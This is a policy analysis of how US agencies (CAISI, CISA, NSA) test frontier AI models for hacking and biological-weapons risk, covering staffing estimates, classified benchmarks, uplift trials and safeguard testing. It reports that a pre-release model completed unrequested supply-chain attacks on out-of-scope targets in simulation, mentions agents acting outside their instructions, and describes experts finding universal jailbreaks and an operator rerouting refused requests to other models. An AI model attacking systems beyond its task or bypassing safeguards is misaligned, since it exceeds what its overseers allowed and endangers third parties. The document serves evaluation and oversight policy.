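The White House removed Collin Burns as CAISI's director in April 2026, four days into the job. He had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was on poor terms with the administration. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising where he had worked. Officials may reasonably worry about a director testing his former employer's models, but a rule against hiring from the leading companies would exclude many of the best candidates, because few people elsewhere have worked on frontier models.

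Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over and resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official described his appointment as interim from the start. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also run CAISI since then, and the Associated Press reported on 8 November that it still had no permanent head.

The centre also became less open. Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. There is no sign that the agreements ended, and Transformer's two sources said testing was continuing. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In August members of Congress began asking why.

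The Associated Press went further and reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. That now looks too broad, since CAISI published the chemistry benchmark in October and the draft on uplift later in November. It seems to have stopped publishing only its assessments of particular models, the work that a customer, a hospital or a foreign government would most want to see.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff have also been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think the connection could bring CAISI more attention and money. The details remain uncertain because the two officials spoke anonymously and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. The critics' worry is more serious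 while the assessments are secret, because outsiders would not notice if a finding had changed.

### How many evaluators would regular testing need?

Congress could require every frontier model to go through CAISI, but the centre would need enough people to test them. If the five companies that have agreements each released four models a year that deserved a full test, CAISI would have roughly 20 a year to evaluate. That is close to its recent pace of about two a month, if its 40 evaluations began with the first agreements in August 2024, though some may have been brief.

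This estimate also assumes that each model needs 12 evaluators for 30 days, with three each for hacking, biology and chemistry, the model's ability to act on its own, and safeguards. Testing twenty models a year would then take 240 person-months. Evaluators also build new tests, write up results and take holidays, so the estimate allows each of them eight months of testing a year. CAISI would need 240 ÷ 8 = 30 evaluators.

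They would cost $9 million a year, excluding computing, assuming $300,000 each for pay, benefits and overheads. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the low and high cases show.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested per year | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Evaluators per model, for 30 days | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Person-months of testing | 60 | 240 | 600 |
| Evaluators needed | 8 | 30 | 75 |
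| Staff cost | $2.4 million | $9 million | $22.5 million |

CAISI could probably manage the low case now. The middle case would occupy most or all of the staff it is likely to have, leaving almost nobody to assess Chinese models or write guidance. The high case would cost more than the $20 million in the House bill, even without any spending on computers.

These figures also assume that models arrive at convenient intervals. With 20 models a year and 30 days of testing for each, an average of 1.6 models would be in testing at any time. If release dates fell at random, three or more tests would overlap on about 23 per cent of days. Three full teams would need 36 people, which is more than the 30 in the middle case, even if all 30 did nothing else. Companies often time their launches to compete, so the overlaps could be worse than this.

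Shorter access creates a similar problem. If Larkfield allowed only ten days with Heron, the same work would take 36 evaluators at once, assuming they could divide it evenly. A law that covered two more developers with four models each would raise the middle estimate from 30 evaluators to 42. The other agencies in TRAINS could do some of this work, and the Energy Department and the NSA already have their own testing roles, but they would need enough staff to meet a fixed timetable.

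## What do CISA and the NSA do, and how are hacking abilities tested?

CISA protects civilian government networks and advises the owners of critical infrastructure. The NSA decides which AI models are good enough at hacking to warrant a government review. CISA has not publicly reported testing a frontier model itself, and the NSA's tests are classified, so much of what the public knows about measuring hacking ability comes from Britain's AI Security Institute.

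### CISA's view of red-teaming

In November 2024, Spring and Bawa set out CISA's position that AI red-teaming belongs within "testing, evaluation, validation and verification" (TEVV), the checks that show whether software is fit for its purpose. Engineers verify a program by checking that it meets its written specification, and validate it by checking that it does what its users need.

Besides the Therac-25, Spring and Bawa gave another example of unpredictable behaviour in ordinary software. In 2021 a flaw in NGINX, a popular web server, let an attacker take control of the whole machine by changing a byte or so of incoming data. They also cited Rice's theorem, which shows that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, and engineers have proved that some small, critical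 ones behave correctly, but nobody can yet do this for a large language model.

The practical case for CISA's position is that agencies can add AI to the security tests they already run instead of setting up a second system. This makes sense for a chatbot that a water company has connected to its network, but it is less useful for finding out whether a new model could help someone attack the company. A model might be fit for its purpose as a programming assistant and also write excellent attack software.

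Spring and Bawa divided CISA's work into three parts. It contributes cybersecurity expertise to pre-release tests by the TRAINS taskforce, which CAISI leads. It tests systems that agencies and companies already use, for instance by trying to break into them, and by late 2024 it had begun to receive requests to do this for large language models. It also helps NIST write standards for AI security testing. Only the first part concerns the dangerous abilities of new models, and CISA has a supporting role in it.

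### CISA's tasks under Executive Order 14409

After Trump signed the order in June 2026, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told a conference that people could "see us all over that executive order", Cybersecurity Dive reported. Most of the order's mentions of CISA concern defending networks.

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance for civilian federal agencies. CISA also had to expand services that use AI for defence, and help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. Those tools can include covered frontier models, which are models the NSA has found to exceed its threshold for hacking ability.

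CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* calls it the clearest enforceable measure for civilian agencies since the order. The directive requires agencies to rely less on fixed severity scores when deciding which software flaws to fix first. CISA linked the change to AI, which is shortening the time needed to find and exploit flaws. Fixed scores are a poor guide in those conditions because a moderately serious flaw that criminals are already exploiting may need fixing before a worse one that nobody has exploited.

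CISA also takes part in a new Treasury-led clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Suppose Heron, the model made by the invented company Larkfield, reports 2,000 suspected flaws in widely used programs. Some will be false alarms and others duplicates, and a program maintained by two volunteers may have 50 flaws waiting for repair. The clearinghouse is supposed to confirm which flaws are real, decide which to fix first and coordinate how the repairs are distributed. When an earlier draft of the order proposed this arrangement, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) described it as a shift away from CISA's central role in identifying flaws and warning about them.

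CISA's role in deciding which models the order covers is mainly advisory. It helps the Treasury and the NSA develop the benchmark. The NSA director must consult CISA's director, among other officials, but the order doesn't give CISA a veto.

### CISA's access to frontier models

In April 2026 CISA did not have access to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed the administration. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model and given more than 40 companies and organisations access to it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The NSA was already using Mythos, and CAISI was reportedly testing it.

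CISA seems to have obtained Anthropic's Mythos by July. *US National Cybersecurity Agency Using Anthropic's Mythos For Bug Hunting* (Asokan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the agency's Attack Surface Evaluation teams were using the model to look for flaws in government code. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not establish how much code the teams had reviewed or how serious the flaws were (The Next Web, 2026). Even if the report is right, it describes CISA using Mythos to test government software rather than testing the model itself. To test the model, CISA would have had to measure how well it found flaws, for example by giving it code whose flaws the testers already knew.

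CISA and the NSA have since worked together on two projects that come closer to model testing. In October the two agencies and NIST's AI centre published ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents act outside their instructions during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices include watching for unexpected activity, confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government. NSA (2026) lists unauthorised access to other systems and the removal of sensitive data among the incidents developers should prepare for.

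On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy at the White House, said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some of the cryptography that keeps messages and payments secret. The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. They did not name the affected systems. They called for faster upgrades because they expect criminals and hostile states to get similar AI abilities.

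The White House has nevertheless left CISA out of its public discussions of its AI task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts say the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA. The agency knows many of these operators through its security services, and the operators would have to act on a warning about a dangerous model.

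### CISA's money and staff

CISA lost roughly a third of its workforce between the start of 2025 and May 2026, and by then it had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left last year. Axios reported that Trump's budget for the next year proposed cutting up to $707 million and 766 full-time jobs. The agency was also planning to hire more than 300 people for critical posts, so its direction was not entirely clear. One industry source said CISA was "at the table, not in the game" on the response to Mythos. Even before the cuts, some experts doubted how well it protected infrastructure.

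Senate appropriators want to reverse some of the decline. On 12 November they proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in the 2027 fiscal year, $77 million more than in 2026. Over $60 million of that would pay for hiring in critical positions. At least $5 million would be available for AI-enabled penetration testing, red-teaming and automated assessments, according to MeriTalk. In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission.

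The $5 million is less than 0.2 per cent of the proposed budget. It is meant to help civilian agencies secure the AI they use and defend themselves against attackers who use AI. It would not pay for a programme to test frontier models before release. The proposal is only a recommendation until Congress passes it and the president signs it.

### The NSA's classified benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing models. The executive order required the NSA, CISA and the Treasury to develop a classified benchmark for hacking, with NIST only consulting. Before the order, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models; the order gave the spy agencies the leading role on hacking.

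The order is unclear about who sets the threshold for a covered frontier model. It tells the three agencies to build the benchmark, determine the threshold, and share assessments with developers "as appropriate". The next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, takes this to mean that the agencies set the threshold and the director decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, thinks the director does both. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office describes the director as deciding when to share assessments with developers.

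Developers may therefore never learn how their models scored. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, objected that a company can decline to join the programme but "can't decline the label" (Breaking Defense, *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, 2026). He is right about models that the NSA can already use, since it can run its benchmark on them without asking the developer. His objection is weaker for unreleased models. If Larkfield keeps Heron on its own computers, the NSA cannot test it until Larkfield provides access.

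The label does not itself require a developer to do anything, but a company that wants to join the classified evaluations may need staff with security clearances, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden. Without cleared staff, Larkfield might not be able to discuss a classified result in enough detail to challenge it or fix the problem.

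Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said on 27 August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". He named no company that had supplied an unreleased model, and Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that his remarks did not establish that the voluntary programme was running. "Access" could also mean using a model through a company's ordinary service.

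The White House had told developers earlier that month that the programme would not include open-weight models, for which early access matters most. The exclusion may reflect the administration's wish for American open models to be adopted around the world, as described in Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The order's text does not exclude open-weight models, and the NSA could still run its benchmark on one once it is public.

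### Outside assessors and the case for secrecy

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* argued that having one official both set and apply the standard weakens the system's credibility. If the NSA's test is flawed, nobody outside the government has both the expertise and the access to notice. The objection is less severe under IAPS's reading of the order, because CISA and the Treasury share responsibility for the threshold, but the public still can't see whether they have any real influence over it.

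The federation proposes that the Department of Defense appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term contracts and already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Because their outside work is limited, they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for federal use.

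Such assessors would be independent of the AI companies but less independent of the NSA, because the agency is part of the Department of Defense, which would choose them and already pays for much of their work. They could probably catch technical mistakes, but would find it harder to challenge a decision the department strongly wanted unless they could also report to Congress or another agency. They would also add time and cost, which the federation considers manageable.

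The NSA has used versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to evaluate the model's ability to find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to a New York Times report that Defense One cites. This experience should help the agency recognise a dangerous hacking tool. It also means the agency may want to use the ability it assesses, and might prefer that some of the flaws a model finds remain unrepaired.

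There is a good case for keeping at least part of the benchmark secret. If the test problems were published, models could learn the answers in training, as with CAISI's chemistry questions. The problems could also reveal which attacks the agency knows how to carry out or detect. Semafor's *View* adds that the government would want to keep early knowledge of what models can do private anyway, because it may have strategic value for both attack and defence. It also argues that the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe, so the secret process probably conceals less than critics fear.

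These arguments apply less well to the programme's rules. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares the programme with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes at least some criteria and outsiders can eventually review the records. By contrast, the White House would not disclose who had seen the finished framework or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

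Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a compromise based on export controls for computer hardware, where the government uses public measures such as processor speed to decide which products need closer examination. For AI, it could publish a threshold for computing power or general ability and keep the hacking tests classified. Larkfield would then know whether to expect a review without learning what the tests contain. This seems better than keeping everything secret, though a threshold for computing power would miss a smaller model that was unusually good at hacking.

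### Single tasks and network ranges

The simplest cyber tests are single tasks with a known answer, like the 40 public challenges that the American and British institutes used in 2024. A computer can check the answers, so testers can run hundreds of them with little effort. These tests are useful for comparing models, but a real intruder usually needs to exploit more than one flaw.

Testers also ask models to find unknown flaws in real software. This is closer to what attackers do, but nobody has a list of the correct answers, so specialists have to confirm each finding. Breaking Defense reports that Mythos can find thousands of such flaws in widely used programs, and checking them all takes a great deal of skilled labour.

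A network range is a simulated computer network, often based on a company's, in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. It must find its way in, move from one machine to another and reach a target the testers chose. Testers record how far it gets as well as whether it finishes. If the simulation is properly isolated, they can observe a complete attack without endangering a real organisation.

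A small improvement in a model's reliability at each step can greatly increase its chance of completing a long attack. Suppose Heron has a 95 per cent chance of completing each step in a 32-step attack, and one failure ends the attempt. Its chance of finishing is 0.95³², or about 19 per cent. With a 98 per cent chance at each step, that rises to about 52 per cent. This calculation is simplified, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often try again after a mistake.

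The AI Security Institute has a 32-step range. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, the early version of Mythos, finished it in three of ten attempts. A later saved version of the model finished it in six of ten. Both results show that the model can carry out a long attack from beginning to end, at least in a simulation.

These results are weaker evidence of how much the model improved between the two tests. For three successes in ten attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. If both versions had a true success rate of 45 per cent, two sets of ten attempts would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The later version may well be better, but testers would need more attempts to be confident.

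An attacker may need only one success. If a model succeeds in 30 per cent of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. That figure overstates the danger to a well-defended company, whose staff may notice the first failed attempt and block the rest. A test range without active defenders can't measure how often that would happen.

Chance also affects whether a model meets a threshold. Suppose the NSA covered any model that finished a range in at least half of its attempts. A model whose true success rate was 45 per cent would be covered about half the time if it made ten attempts, but only about 18 per cent of the time if it made 100. The NSA has not said whether it uses such a rule or how many attempts it makes, so outsiders can't judge how often its decisions depend on luck.

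### The September 2026 results for GPT-6 Astra

On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, against targets outside the scope of its task. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or a service that the target relies on. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

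The attacks took place in a simulation, so they harmed nobody. Because the filters were off, the results don't show how often the public version would complete an attack outside its instructions. But the comparison with the earlier model is worrying, since Astra was more than four times as likely to complete such an attack.

The 32-step range measures whether a model can do what testers ask, while the Astra result also concerns what a model does without being asked. This difference has mattered more since some models reached real companies' systems during tests in 2026. Executive Order 14409 defines a covered frontier model by its "advanced cyber capabilities" alone, so two models with the same hacking skill would presumably get the same designation, even if one followed its instructions and the other regularly attacked systems it had been told nothing about.

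## How is a model tested for help with biological weapons?

Officials who order a biological test want to know how much uplift a model gives, meaning how far it would enable someone to do harm they could not otherwise do. If 10 per cent of people could finish a task using only the internet, and 25 per cent could finish it using both the internet and the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points, and the success rate is two and a half times as high.

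A model can answer many questions about viruses correctly and still provide little uplift, because much of that information is in textbooks. But public information can be hard to assemble. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that getting one combined answer is very different from "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

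The result also depends on what the model is compared with. If people can already download a model that gives the same help, a new one adds little for an attacker, even though both are dangerous. Officials deciding whether to delay a release need to know what that model adds, but planning the country's defences requires knowing how much help all the available models give.

Uplift for novices and uplift for experts are separate risks. There are many novices, and a model could give some of them the skill to make a weapon that others have made. There are far fewer trained experts, but a model might help them make something new or do in months what would have taken years. A test on novices is a poor guide to what experts could do with a model, because a beginner may follow a wrong answer for weeks, while a virologist would spot the mistake and use the rest of the answer.

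### Question sets and troubleshooting tests

The cheapest method is to give the model an exam. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in chemistry and one in biology, on subjects such as designing experiments and laboratory technique. Specialists, most of them with PhDs, averaged 48 per cent in chemistry and 38 per cent in biology. Models began to outscore them in biology in early 2024. By late 2025 the best model's biology score was about 60 per cent higher than the specialists', which implies a mark of roughly 61 per cent.

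Troubleshooting questions are a harder test. The testers describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask what caused it and how to fix it, a skill people usually learn from experience. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 such questions. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the parts they took, while recent models scored between 55 and 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

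Novices who took the test with a model's help scored only 28 per cent. They may have used weaker models than the highest-scoring ones, but they probably also asked poor questions or rejected good answers. A model's score on its own can therefore overstate how well a beginner would do with its help.

The AI Security Institute also tests models with photographs like those a confused beginner might send from the laboratory. Until 2025 the models' advice was far worse than a PhD student's, but that year some models beat the experts. In a longer exercise, models write complete instructions for an experiment, which other AI models mark out of ten. A mark below five means something essential is missing. The institute's staff tried some of the instructions in a real laboratory to check the marks. The institute says that ensuring automatic marking is reliable remains a significant part of its work.

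These tests are quick to run once they're written, and testers can repeat them on every new model. They were most useful while models did worse than experts. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, explains that companies could then use low scores to help rule out serious danger. Models now beat experts on most such tests, so the scores no longer provide that reassurance. But high scores don't prove that a beginner could do the laboratory work, because the tests don't include any.

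### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, a biologist plays the attacker in a long conversation with the model. The biologist can follow up on a vague answer, pretend to be stuck or ask for the next step. The biologist then judges whether the advice is accurate and would help someone cause harm.

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, tested a chatbot that offered steps he had not requested. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he told the New York Times, as quoted in SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). The chatbot's developer added safeguards after his test, but he considered them insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said that such answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

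A fixed set of questions would probably have missed what alarmed Relman, since nobody would have written a question about it. But Relman is an expert who could tell which answers were good and what to ask next, and a novice might have got lost early in the same conversation. The companies' reply is also incomplete, because a model can provide uplift by assembling public information that a novice would not have found. Red-teaming alone cannot settle this disagreement, because it does not measure what the same person could have done without the model.

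### Proxy tasks with harmless materials

Testers have to put people in a laboratory to find out whether they can carry out the model's advice. They can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a proxy task that requires similar skills but uses harmless materials.

The AI Security Institute reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But the institute's published summary does not give a success rate for people without a model, so readers can't calculate how much the model helped. The heaviest users may also have been the most determined participants, who would have done better anyway.

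A proxy also covers only part of what an attacker would have to do. The volunteers work in an equipped laboratory with materials somebody else bought, and they have no reason to hide their work.

### The randomised trial of 2025

A randomised trial adds the missing comparison by assigning people by chance to work with or without a model, so that the two groups should otherwise be much alike. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The researchers ran it for Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025.

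The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone first received four hours of training in how to use AI models, and then had up to 39 four-hour sessions in the laboratory.

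The participants worked alone on five tasks involving the skills needed to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. The result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions. They had expected 27 per cent of the people with models to finish, and 12 per cent of those without.

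The people with models did somewhat better on most of the separate tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without models, and they finished about six days sooner on average. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The models seem to have helped people start work and get further, but few reached the end.

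Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial was too small to measure uplift precisely. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". The researchers had sized the trial assuming that about 19 per cent of the internet group would finish. At the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if the models had truly doubled the odds of success.

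### What the 1.4-fold estimate means

Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a novice with AI was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If their statistical assumptions hold, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62.

Suppose a novice has a 20 per cent chance of completing such a task without AI. The trial's central estimate is that an AI model would raise that chance to 28 per cent, but the interval runs from about 15 to about 52 per cent. The model might therefore slightly hinder beginners, make no difference or more than double their chances. The researchers put the probability of at least some benefit at about 86 per cent.

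These figures make a fivefold or tenfold improvement very unlikely, at least for the models and people in the trial. That is useful evidence against the more dramatic predictions of early 2025. But even a 1.4-fold improvement would mean 40 per cent more successes for the same number of attempts.

The estimate deserves less confidence than the main result because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It also applies to a single typical task. For completing all three core tasks, the same statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

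The AI Security Institute found a much larger effect when it tested writing instead of laboratory work. Non-experts wrote instructions for a virology procedure, and those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible set as those who used only the internet (the interval was 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 54 per cent of the model group would have.

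The models of 2025 plausibly helped beginners much more with planning an experiment than with carrying it out. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see how to do things. Scale AI's researchers also found a large effect when novices answered biology questions. The novices got about 17 per cent right with a model and 5 per cent without, according to *Novice Uplift?*, a critique that stresses that both scores were low and that the work took place on computers.

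### Would the result be the same with 2026 models?

The trial used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the seventh week. All of these are now well behind the frontier, so the main question for 2026 is whether the participants failed because laboratory work is hard to learn from text or because the models gave bad advice.

The trial's records suggest that bad advice was a large part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for SecureBio and the think tank RAND. They examined a task that included choosing materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) completed the task, which made it look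 as though most had failed at the hands-on work.

But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. According to the reanalysis, only 29 people had a workable plan in their final attempt. Since 12 succeeded, the success rate for the laboratory work could have been as high as 41 per cent. It may have been lower for the whole group, because the people who chose the right materials may also have been better in the laboratory.

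Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes and handle badly written requests better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from current models, but nobody has published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models to measure it.

The way participants used the models may also have lowered the result. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although models can often diagnose a problem from one. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, unlike in the AI Security Institute's studies. A determined attacker would also have more than the trial's eight weeks to practise. On the other hand, participants did not have to solve some of the hardest practical problems, including setting up a laboratory.

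New trials are affordable but slow. This one cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and took four people more than a year to prepare and run. Two a year at that price would take about a quarter of CAISI's $15 million for 2026. Executive Order 14409 does not cover biology, and its 30-day review would be too short for an eight-week trial even if it did. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was under way.

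METR's author, who helped run the trial, proposes holding trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. If a trial revealed a problem, the developer could tighten the safeguards on a model it had already released. This seems the most practical arrangement for models that companies run on their own computers. It would not work for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall, so a government would need the evidence before their release.

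Trials with experts would be harder still because few suitable participants exist, success is difficult to define when the task is to invent something new, and the work itself could be dangerous. METR's author wants researchers to start with pilot studies now.

### Testing the safeguards against biological misuse

The AI Security Institute's experts tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for a universal jailbreak that would unlock answers about biological misuse. They found one for the older system in ten minutes, using a method that was already public. Finding one for the newer system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new method.

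This is progress, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. But the experts got past the defences of both systems, and the figures cover only those two. The institute found that some other recent models were still vulnerable to basic, widely known attacks. How much a developer had spent on defences seemed to matter more than how advanced its model was. The hours of effort also don't measure whether the answers were correct or whether a beginner could use them.

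Testers should also count how often the safeguards block legitimate work. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information behind a bioweapon "is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine". A filter that blocked all questions about viruses could pass every attack test but would be useless to people who develop vaccines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore vet some users and give them fuller access, which means testers have to check the vetting as well as the filter.

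Attackers can also switch to other models. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had disrupted five cases of activity that could have supported biological weapons, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. In one case, the user worked through another company's platform, which automatically sent requests that Claude refused to models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned under new identities. Testing only Claude's filter would not have revealed the rerouting or the operator's return.

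In another case, Anthropic's filters kept a researcher from using its stronger models, and the company estimated that the weaker ones had provided only limited uplift. Outsiders cannot check this estimate. The users in both cases were apparently professional scientists or worked with them, so a trial on novices would not have measured how much a model could help them.

### What developers conclude about their own models

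Anthropic sorts chemical and biological risks into two levels. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic harm. CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapon and better-equipped attackers.

In June 2026 Anthropic said it was treating its model Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July it also put Opus 5 at CB-1. Anthropic says it later released Sonnet 5.5 with the same biological protections as Opus 5.

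OpenAI uses a level called "High", which for biology broadly means that a model could significantly help novices make known biological threats. OpenAI says its models were approaching this level in June 2025, when it announced stronger safeguards and more testing with outside experts.

Developers reported all of these findings themselves, partly as a precaution. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes tests that included uplift trials, expert red-teaming and sets of questions. The company could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold then in force, so it applied the stronger protections. A developer can reasonably do this without showing that a novice could make a weapon, so these decisions don't contradict the Active Site trial, which found no clear effect with some of the same models.

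The developer also sets the threshold. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under a later version, a model reaches the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it looks like a higher threshold, since a model could save an expert team years of work without replacing its best scientist.

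Outsiders can do little to check a CB-2 finding. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's finding on Mythos 5.1, noted that the company depended on tests that need a lot of human labour. The newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May 2026. Outsiders can't rerun a panel of experts as they could a set of questions, though human judgement may well be the right way to answer such a difficult question.

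### Who in the US government could run these tests?

The agencies in the TRAINS taskforce have different expertise. CAISI knows how to test models, the National Institutes of Health knows civilian biology, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security have the biodefence specialists and the classified knowledge about weapons.

The government has lost some of its testing experience. Steph Guerra, who built up NIST's capacity to evaluate models for national-security risks, now works on biosecurity at RAND, as she explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). No agency has a publicly announced role in classified biological testing like the one the NSA has in testing for hacking, and Biden's instruction to plan such biological tests lapsed with his memorandum.

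In October 2026 the British government announced a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab and another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. OpenAI and Anthropic will give up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits will help the scientists, but a lab that relied on donated credits to study the donors' own models would need firm rules to protect its independence.

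As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires a developer to test a model for biological misuse. Several pending bills would require it. California and the European Union already require some developers to assess catastrophic risks, which can include biological weapons.

### Biological design tools

Some AI models produce DNA or protein sequences instead of text. Scientists use these biological design tools for tasks such as looking for new medicines. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These viruses were harmless to people, but they showed that an AI model could design a whole working virus.

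The usual tests don't suit these tools, because there may be no conversation to red-team and a novice would probably not know what to do with a sequence. The more relevant measure is expert uplift, meaning whether a trained team gets a working design sooner, or gets one it could not have produced without the tool. To check this properly, testers have to make the design, which they cannot do safely if it might be dangerous. They can test the tool on harmless organisms, as the Stanford and Arc researchers did, but then they have to guess how well the result applies to dangerous ones.

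A fairly small model trained on good biological data can be very capable. A new law could restore the lower computing threshold that Biden's 2023 order set for such models. But it would then cover many university laboratories, which have far fewer staff for testing and paperwork than a large AI company.

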